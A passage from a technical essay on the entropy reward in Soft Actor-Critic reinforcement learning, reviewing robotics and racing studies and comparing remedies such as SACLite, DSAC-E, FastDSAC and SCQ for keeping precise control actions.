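The target entropy gives a rough idea of how precise these robots had to be. The table converts each target into the width of a uniform policy with the same entropy:

| Version | Target entropy per command | Equivalent width |
|---|---|---|
| Usual SAC setting | −1 | 0.37 |
| Sabatini and colleagues, four-legged robots | −0.167 | 0.85 |
| Sabatini and colleagues, humanoids | −0.5 | 0.61 |
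| FastSAC, walking | 0 | 1.00 |
| FastSAC, following human motion | −0.5 | 0.61 |
| FlashSAC | −0.48 | 0.62 |

Sabatini and colleagues list a "target entropy scale", which is interpreted in the table as a negative number per command, following the usual convention. Like Seo and colleagues, they derive action ranges from joint limits, so a given width is not always the same share of the range.

All of these targets allow more randomness than the usual setting. Kim and colleagues also varied FlashSAC's target, which they specify as a standard deviation, from 0.05 to 0.25, equivalent to entropies from −1.58 to 0.03 per command. Final scores were similar on four tasks, two in which a robot hand turns a cube and two in which a G1 walks.

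If these tasks had required narrow commands in most states, the loosest entropy targets should have done clearly worse, so the tasks probably don't need constant precision. They may still need it in a few critical states, because the target applies to average entropy, and a policy can be precise during a stumble and more random the rest of the time.

The walking rewards also penalise small errors only lightly. By Sabatini and colleagues' formula, an error of 0.1 metres per second reduces the reward for forward and sideways velocity by only 4 per cent. The commands set target positions for the joints, and the robot can adjust them 50 times a second. Success on these tasks is therefore evidence that SAC can handle many joints, but only weak evidence against a reversal in states where a single wrong command is disastrous.

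### A precise goal with forgiving actions

In one recent comparison, SAC far outperformed PPO on a task with tight tolerances. *PPO vs. SAC* (Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu, 2026) tested both on a simulated spacecraft with two four-joint arms. Each hand had to finish within 1 centimetre of its target and 15 degrees of the correct heading. Over five seeds, SAC succeeded in 78.6 per cent of episodes and PPO in 7.4 per cent. SAC kept the entropy reward, with the usual entropy target of −1 per command, or −8 in total.

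PPO brought both hands within 5 centimetres of their targets in about half its episodes, but then tended to hover there and collect the reward for being close. Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu tested three possible causes, using single training runs:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Give PPO the same discount factor as SAC, 0.97 instead of 0.99 | PPO's success fell from 10% to 4% |
| Train PPO for longer | One run levelled off at 15–22% by 16 million steps; the best configuration reached only 1% at 50 million |
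| Remove the income from hovering | SAC fell from 84% to 54%, PPO from 10% to 0% |

They conclude that PPO rarely completes the task by chance and discards each success after a few updates, whereas SAC can learn from a stored success many times. The control runs make the discount factor and training time unlikely explanations, but they don't test the effect of replay directly.

The goal is precise, but the individual actions don't have to be. One command turns a joint by at most 0.05 radians. That would move a hand by 2.5 centimetres if it were half a metre from the joint, and the next command could reverse the movement. A miss does not end the episode, and the penalty for bringing the arms too close together is at most 0.5 per step. The reversal condition requires a miss to be worse than taking the poor route, and this task has no obvious miss of that kind. SAC's success is therefore weak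 evidence against the entropy explanation.

The entropy reward may even have helped SAC complete the task. If the policy's entropy stays near −8, the bonus becomes a penalty of about 8α per step until the agent completes the task. At α = 0.2, the penalty would be about 1.6 per step, a large part of the roughly 2.5 reward per step that PPO earned by hovering. Automatic tuning of α may have made the actual penalty much smaller.

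### Racing and plug insertion

Racing a car at the limit of its grip is a better test of precision, because a small error can lose far more time than a cautious line. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, an agent trained with a version of SAC to race in a realistic driving game. It controlled steering and acceleration ten times a second. In time trials in 2021, it beat a leading human driver on each of three tracks. The closest contest was on Lago Maggiore, where GT Sophy's time was 114.249 seconds and the human driver's was 114.466.

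GT Sophy was less successful at first when racing alongside people. In July 2021, four top players beat a team of GT Sophy cars by 86 points to 70, according to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy five years on from Nature cover to open frontier*. An improved version won the October rematch by 104 to 52.

GT Sophy did have an entropy reward, but it was very small. Wurman and colleagues fixed α at 0.01 and counted entropy only at the end of each multi-step target, which was seven steps long in the October version. Even if entropy counted at every step, keeping both commands within a hundredth of their range would lower the entropy reward by only 0.09 per step, a twentieth of the figure calculated earlier for Zhang and colleagues' car at α = 0.2.

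The main reward is the car's progress along the track in metres. At 200 kilometres per hour, the car covers 5.6 metres per step, so the lost bonus is less than 2 per cent of the progress reward, before any weighting. Counting entropy only every seventh step reduces this to about 0.2 per cent. GT Sophy is good evidence that SAC can learn precise control when the task reward is much larger than the bonus, as the reversal condition predicts.

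GT Sophy's speed also depended on its critics, which predict a distribution of returns. Wurman and colleagues found that without this feature, it would not have been faster than the best human on Lago Maggiore.

Real robots have also learned precise insertion with systems that build on RLPD. Researchers at the University of Washington used one such system, described in *SERL* (2024), to train a robot arm to insert a peg. After 20 demonstrations and 19 minutes of training, the arm succeeded in all 100 attempts. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a person corrected the robot during training, and success rates on several representative tasks rose to 100 per cent.

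*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the person with automatic interventions. After eight minutes of training, its system inserted a USB connector in all 50 attempts, compared with 20 out of 50 for SERL. With an ordinary plug, it succeeded in all 50 attempts and SERL in none. Guidance during training can evidently determine whether a robot learns a precise task in the time available.

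These insertion results would count against the entropy explanation only if the systems used an entropy reward. Ball and colleagues' recommended settings for RLPD omit that reward but keep the actor entropy term, with a target of −0.5 per command. A system with these settings can succeed at precise work even if the entropy reward is harmful.

### What each comparison changes

SAC and PPO differ in more than their use of entropy. In the space-robot study, they also differed in data reuse, discount factor, network size, batch size and input scaling. PPO also had a small entropy term, with a weight of 0.005, as it did for the four-legged robots in Sabatini and colleagues' study. A performance gap in either direction therefore can't be attributed to entropy without further tests.

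FastTD3 is a closer comparison because it also learns from stored data, but it lacks SAC's random policy and both entropy terms.

*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) tests the actor entropy term on its own. In this study, SAC explored poorly when the simulator did not periodically return the robot to a starting position. The researchers removed the Q-values from the policy's objective, leaving only entropy, and ran each setting ten times. The agent kept reaching the goal, and it earned more reward than the original version at every target entropy except the default of −2. The actor entropy term was therefore not enough to cause the poor exploration. The entropy reward could still be a cause, because standard SAC includes it in the Q-values the researchers removed.

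SACLite and the similar tests by Ball and colleagues and Asad and colleagues are better evidence that the entropy reward can harm learning, because they remove only that reward. SACLite brought no clear gain on ordinary locomotion, so the success of FastSAC and FlashSAC at walking is compatible with the reward causing harm on other tasks.

None of these tests measured whether the entropy reward had reversed the ranking of actions in critical states. SAC-AdaEnt came closer to measuring this, but its switching rule was unreliable. The main ablations of FastSAC and FlashSAC varied the critics, the amount of data and the exploration settings, but did not remove the entropy reward by itself, so it is unclear whether that reward helped or hindered their robots in learning to walk.

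## What can be done to keep precise actions?

The most direct remedy is SACLite, which removes the wrong ranking by leaving entropy out of the critics' targets. The agent still explores through the actor entropy term. It loses only the incentive to seek later states where it can act more randomly, though that incentive may sometimes have helped it find a good strategy. Most other remedies keep the entropy reward and change its size or shape, or move the randomness to commands that don't need precision.

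### Temperature as a price

Automatic tuning treats entropy as a constraint. The agent maximises return on condition that its average entropy H is at least a target H̄. The usual way to solve such a problem is to add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier, which here is the temperature:

reward + α (H − H̄)

The temperature α is the amount of reward the agent will give up for one more unit of entropy. Zhan and colleagues tune α by minimising α(H − H̄) with respect to α, where H is the policy's entropy and H̄ is the target. The slope of this expression is H − H̄, which is negative when entropy is below the target, so minimising it raises α.

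Haarnoja and colleagues designed the rule to constrain only the average entropy over the visited states, contrary to Zhan and colleagues' objection that it requires the same randomness in every situation.

The usual target of −1 per command, or a uniform spread over 18 per cent of the range, also corresponds to a bell curve with a particular standard deviation σ. Kim and colleagues convert between entropy and σ with the formula

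H = ½ ln(2πeσ²)

which gives σ = 0.089 for an entropy of −1, ignoring the squashing. A policy with that spread would land within 0.1 of its mean only about 74 per cent of the time.

Because the target applies to average entropy, the policy can be more precise in some states if it is less precise in others. Suppose a command must stay within a band of width 0.02 in some states, where its entropy is −3.91, and can take any value in the others, where its entropy is at most 0.69. The policy can meet the target as long as the precise states make up no more than 37 per cent of the average. Above that share, the rule keeps raising α until the agent becomes less precise or avoids those states. Taking the poor route can then satisfy the constraint with the least loss of reward.

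Automatic tuning can therefore shrink or enlarge the reversal, depending on the target. A lower target lowers α and so leads to fewer reversals, but the agent then explores less in every state. A target of −3 per command is equivalent to a standard deviation of only 0.012.

### One price for every state

With a single temperature, the policy can still become more precise in states where errors lose a lot of reward. A single temperature is even the efficient choice if the goal is average entropy, because one more unit of entropy then reduces reward by the same amount in every state. But how much an agent needs to explore a state has little to do with how much reward it loses by acting more randomly there.

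Suppose the agent has to choose between a precise route and a poor one. The precise route returns 1 more but requires two commands to stay within a hundredth of their range. Elsewhere, in an easy state, the agent has two equally wide options whose estimated values differ by 0.5, and the lower estimate may be wrong. The reversal condition and the Boltzmann policy give these results:

| Temperature α | Odds of the precise route against the poor one | How often the agent tries the lower-rated easy option |
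|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49,000 to 1 | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 2.2 to 1 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 1 to 67 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1,350 | 27% |

At 0.05 the agent takes the precise route but almost never checks the easy option, while at 0.2 it checks that option regularly but no longer takes the precise route.

A temperature that depends on the state could separate the two needs. Let α_c be the temperature in the critical state and α_e the temperature on the poor route. Repeating the earlier calculation, the poor route ranks first when

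R_good − R_poor < α_e ln W − α_c ln w

In the six-state example, W is 2, w is 0.2 and the difference in return is 2. With both temperatures at 1, the right side is 2.30, which exceeds the difference in return, so the ranking reverses. Lowering α_c alone to 0.1 reduces the right side to 0.85 and restores the correct order. The right side stays above zero even as α_c approaches zero, because the poor route still receives its own bonus of α_e ln W.

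The designer can remove that remainder by measuring entropy relative to a uniform policy, so that a uniform policy gets no bonus and any other policy is penalized. The right side then becomes α_c ln(W/w), or 0.23. With a single temperature, this change would add the same constant to both routes and not change their ranking.

Setting the temperature locally is difficult because it requires knowing which states are critical. SAC-AdaEnt, the test algorithm from Zhang and colleagues, does this crudely by dropping the entropy reward in states where the soft and plain values look too different. A local temperature also hinders exploration, because it makes the agent least random where the successful band is narrowest, which is where an agent that hasn't yet found the band most needs to search. Lowering the temperature only after the agent starts to succeed would reduce this problem.

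### A budget for the whole trajectory

Zhan and colleagues instead constrain the discounted sum of entropy over a trajectory. Their algorithm, DSAC-E, builds on DSAC-T, a version of SAC whose critics predict a distribution of returns. It trains one critic, Q_r, on rewards and another, Q_e, on later entropy, with the targets

y_r = r + γ Q_r(s′, a′)

y_e = γ ( H(π(·|s′)) + Q_e(s′, a′) )

Neither target contains α. The actor then maximises

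Q_r(s, a) + α ( Q_e(s, a) − ln π(a|s) )

At the same temperature, DSAC-E ranks actions exactly as SAC does, because the sum Q_r + αQ_e is the ordinary soft Q-value. In the six-state example, the good side has Q_r = 0.99 and Q_e = −1.59, while the bad side has Q_r = −0.99 and Q_e = 0.69. At α = 1, the sums are −0.60 and −0.30, so the bad side still ranks first.

Keeping the two critics separate does help when the temperature changes. If α falls to 0.5, the same critics immediately give 0.19 for the good side and −0.65 for the bad side. SAC's single critic would have to relearn its values, and until then it could keep steering the actor the wrong way. A designer could also delete αQ_e from the actor's objective, which would leave SACLite's update.

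The budget for the trajectory is ρH₀/(1 − γ), where H₀ is the usual target of −1 per command and ρ is a scaling factor. At ρ = 1, this constraint would be the same as the usual one if the states in each training batch matched those the current policy visits in the long run. Every later step would then have the same average entropy H, and the discounted total would be H/(1 − γ). In practice, batches also contain old states. The new rule sums entropy from those states onward under the current policy, so the old states themselves count for less.

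Zhan and colleagues tested DSAC-E on eight standard simulated tasks, with five runs each. These were the average final returns on four walking and hopping tasks:

| Task | DSAC-E | DSAC-T | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,542 | 10,829 | 9,336 |
| Ant | 8,640 | 7,086 | 6,427 |
| Walker2d | 7,780 | 6,424 | 6,201 |
| Hopper | 3,901 | 3,660 | 2,483 |

The lead over DSAC-T on Hopper is smaller than the variation between runs. On the task of balancing a double pendulum upright, all three algorithms reached the same score.

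A lower entropy target explains part of the gain. On Humanoid and Walker2d, Zhan and colleagues set ρ to 20, because random actions easily make these robots fall. This makes the target entropy −20 per command, which is the entropy of a uniform distribution over an interval two billionths of a unit wide. If the actor's distribution cannot become that narrow, the tuning rule will keep pushing α towards zero, and any reversal will eventually disappear.

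In the paper's ablation on Humanoid, giving DSAC-T the lower target raised its score by 626, splitting the critics added 331, and the trajectory budget added another 756. With ρ at 30, DSAC-E's score fell back to 11,747, which the paper attributes to reduced exploration.

Their theoretical argument is weaker. They show that a smaller entropy budget raises an upper bound on return, but a higher bound doesn't imply a higher return. As the budget falls, the bound keeps rising even after the measured return starts to drop.

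### Moving randomness between joints

Robots with many joints rarely need all of them to be precise at once. *FastDSAC* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to keep the target entropy high. Its actor computes the usual spread for each joint and multiplies it by a weight. The weights come from a softmax function and are scaled to average 1, so the actor can raise one joint's weight, and with it the noise in that joint, only by lowering the weight of others.

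They set the total target entropy to zero, which is equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.24 per command if all commands are equally random. With 61 commands, each between −1 and 1, the policy could keep 18 within a tenth of their range in every state and still meet the target if it chose the rest uniformly at random.

The entropy depends on the logarithms of the weights, so it can change even when their average is fixed. If two joints have weights of 1.9 and 0.1, their average is still 1, but their combined entropy is 1.66 lower than with equal weights. Unless the actor then increases the underlying spreads, the tuning rule will raise α.

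In one task, a simulated humanoid controlled by 61 commands has to redirect a basketball. The trained policy gave the left thumb up to eight times the average weight. As the ball hit the robot, the weights for its legs, torso and right arm fell almost to zero. The robot bounced the ball off its torso and stayed standing, while the robot trained with FastTD3 hit the ball with its hands and fell over.

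FastDSAC's final return was about 1.8 times FastTD3's on this task and 3.5 times on a difficult balancing task, over five seeds. It matched or beat FastTD3 on most of the 35 tasks tested. Because the two methods also have different critics, Xue and colleagues tested the effect of the weights separately on 12 tasks. Removing the weights lowered final returns and made results less consistent on the harder tasks, but FastDSAC without them still often beat the other baselines.

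A second ablation shows that a low entropy target can reduce returns. With the usual target of −61 on the basketball task, some runs stopped improving at a return of around 300, and the average reached about 650. With a target of zero, returns reached about 1,030. Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to the policy losing its randomness before it has learned to coordinate the whole body. The test used three seeds per setting, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

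FastDSAC reduces noise in the joints that need precision, but it does not correct the ranking of later states, because its critics' targets still contain the entropy reward. A thumb that can move freely adds the same entropy to the precise route and the poor one, so it does not make up for the bonus the precise route loses on every command that must be precise. A high entropy target may make the critics more likely to rank the poor route above the precise one, because it keeps α higher.

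With this method, the agent explores less with the joints that have low weights, so it seldom discovers better ways to use them. In a hurdling task, the best fixed setting made the weights nearly equal, so concentrating the noise in a few joints does not always help.

### Limiting the penalty for precision

Another remedy limits how much bonus a precise policy can lose. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCQ*, replace entropy, which has no lower limit, with a score that stays between 0 and 1 for each command, in both the actor and the critics. If ℓ is −ln of the probability density for that command, the score is

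h = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ + 0.3)/0.55))

The table compares the bonus lost by acting uniformly within a band with the bonus for acting uniformly from −1 to 1, in multiples of the ordinary temperature:

| Band width | Ordinary entropy | SCQ, same α | SCQ, α 2.9 times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.30 | 0.77 | 2.23 |
| 0.02 | 4.61 | 0.86 | 2.47 |
| 0.002 | 6.91 | 0.86 | 2.47 |

The last column matters because SCQ also tunes its temperature. Near the standard deviation of 0.1 that Wu and colleagues use to set the target, widening the policy raises their score only about a third as fast as it raises ordinary entropy. SCQ would therefore need a temperature about 2.9 times as high to maintain that spread. After this adjustment, the score barely helps when a command must stay within a tenth of its range. It still greatly reduces the loss for much narrower bands, but the wrong ranking remains.

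The score also changes the incentive to end an episode. It is always positive, so a balancing robot no longer gains by falling over to escape negative entropy. But an agent that can finish early, as on the five-node chain, still has a reason to keep going, because a longer episode collects more of the score.

Wu and colleagues address a different problem. They argue that negative entropy terms make the policy's mean swing back and forth, which keeps changing the actions the critics must evaluate and can make learning unstable. To test this, they clipped the terms, setting every negative one to zero and leaving the positive ones unchanged. A simulated robot hand learned to open a door, use a hammer and turn a pen, starting from one demonstration of each. Clipping raised the hand's evaluation score, averaged over training, from 0.485 to 0.532, though it barely helped with the door. SCQ's smooth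 score raised the average further, to 0.581.

This is decent evidence that negative entropy can hurt learning, but it doesn't show why. Wu and colleagues intended clipping to steady the updates, and it does, but it also caps the penalty for precise states at 0.69α per command, so it could have corrected some rankings too. They did not compare the rankings that soft and plain critics produce.

In a real-robot test of precision, an arm learned to align itself to within about 0.2 millimetres, and both SCQ and ordinary SAC succeeded in all ten trials. SAC used the usual entropy target and kept entropy in its critics, so the entropy reward did not prevent precise control here. SCQ did better on the other three robots, succeeding in 24 of 30 trials compared with 9 for SAC. The two systems also had different entropy targets, so the new score may not explain the whole difference.

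SCQ's drawback is that it encourages little exploration once a policy has become very narrow. The score is then almost flat, so widening the policy barely raises it. If the policy has narrowed around the wrong action, the bonus does little to move it away.

### Rescaling rewards and lowering the temperature

Scaling up the rewards is equivalent to lowering a fixed temperature, so it makes reversals rarer but also reduces exploration. If the temperature α is tuned automatically, rescaling eventually has no effect, because α grows by the same factor and the same policy still meets the entropy target.

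This equivalence no longer holds when α has a lower limit. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang, 2026) trains several algorithms to steer an underwater vehicle along a pipeline. For SAC, it multiplies the rewards in the critics' targets by 0.1 and keeps α at or above 0.018. In the original reward units, that limit is 0.18, close to the fixed temperature of 0.2 in Zhang and colleagues' vehicle experiments. The limit preserves some exploration, but it also means that tuning α cannot remove reversals that persist at 0.18.

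They also reduced SAC's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 to shorten its planning horizon relative to the bonus for completing the route. If entropy is constant, this reduces the total future entropy bonus in the critics' values from 99 times the per-step bonus to 19 times. The lower discount factor discounts distant task rewards just as heavily, so it can also hide the benefit of a precise manoeuvre whose reward comes late.

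Another way to shrink the entropy reward is to leave some of the entropy terms out of multi-step targets. Kleuker and colleagues describe earlier work that found these terms destabilising and kept only the last one. In their own experiments, they kept every term, and multi-step targets with replayed data still improved SAC on continuous control. Instability is therefore not a general reason to drop the terms, but a designer may still want to drop them to reduce misranking.

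Gradually lowering α lets the agent explore early and makes it less likely to favor an imprecise route later, but the final value must suit the task. If the precise route's return is 0.4 higher and the route requires five commands to stay within a tenth of their range, α has to fall below 0.4/(5 ln 10), or about 0.035. Designers rarely know the difference in return or the required precision in advance, and lowering α too far needlessly reduces exploration.

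The starting temperature matters too. In the six-state example, an exact agent at α = 1 still takes the good route 43 per cent of the time, so it keeps collecting the data it will need when the ranking changes. On the five-node chain at α = 0.2, the agent almost never completes the last move, so it may have nothing useful in memory when the temperature falls. Lowering the temperature corrects the objective immediately, but the networks still have to unlearn what they learned under the earlier one, as happened with the walking robot that did the splits.

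PPO can have a milder version of this problem. Chin and colleagues warn that late in training its entropy bonus can pull the policy away from a deterministic solution that works well. PPO's bonus does not enter the value estimates, so it causes this by adding noise rather than by misranking actions. They kept a rolling score of successes, minus half the rates of flips and of safety violations, and saved the policy whenever the score reached a new high. This does not reduce exploration, because training continues as before, but it can only preserve a good policy that the agent has already found.
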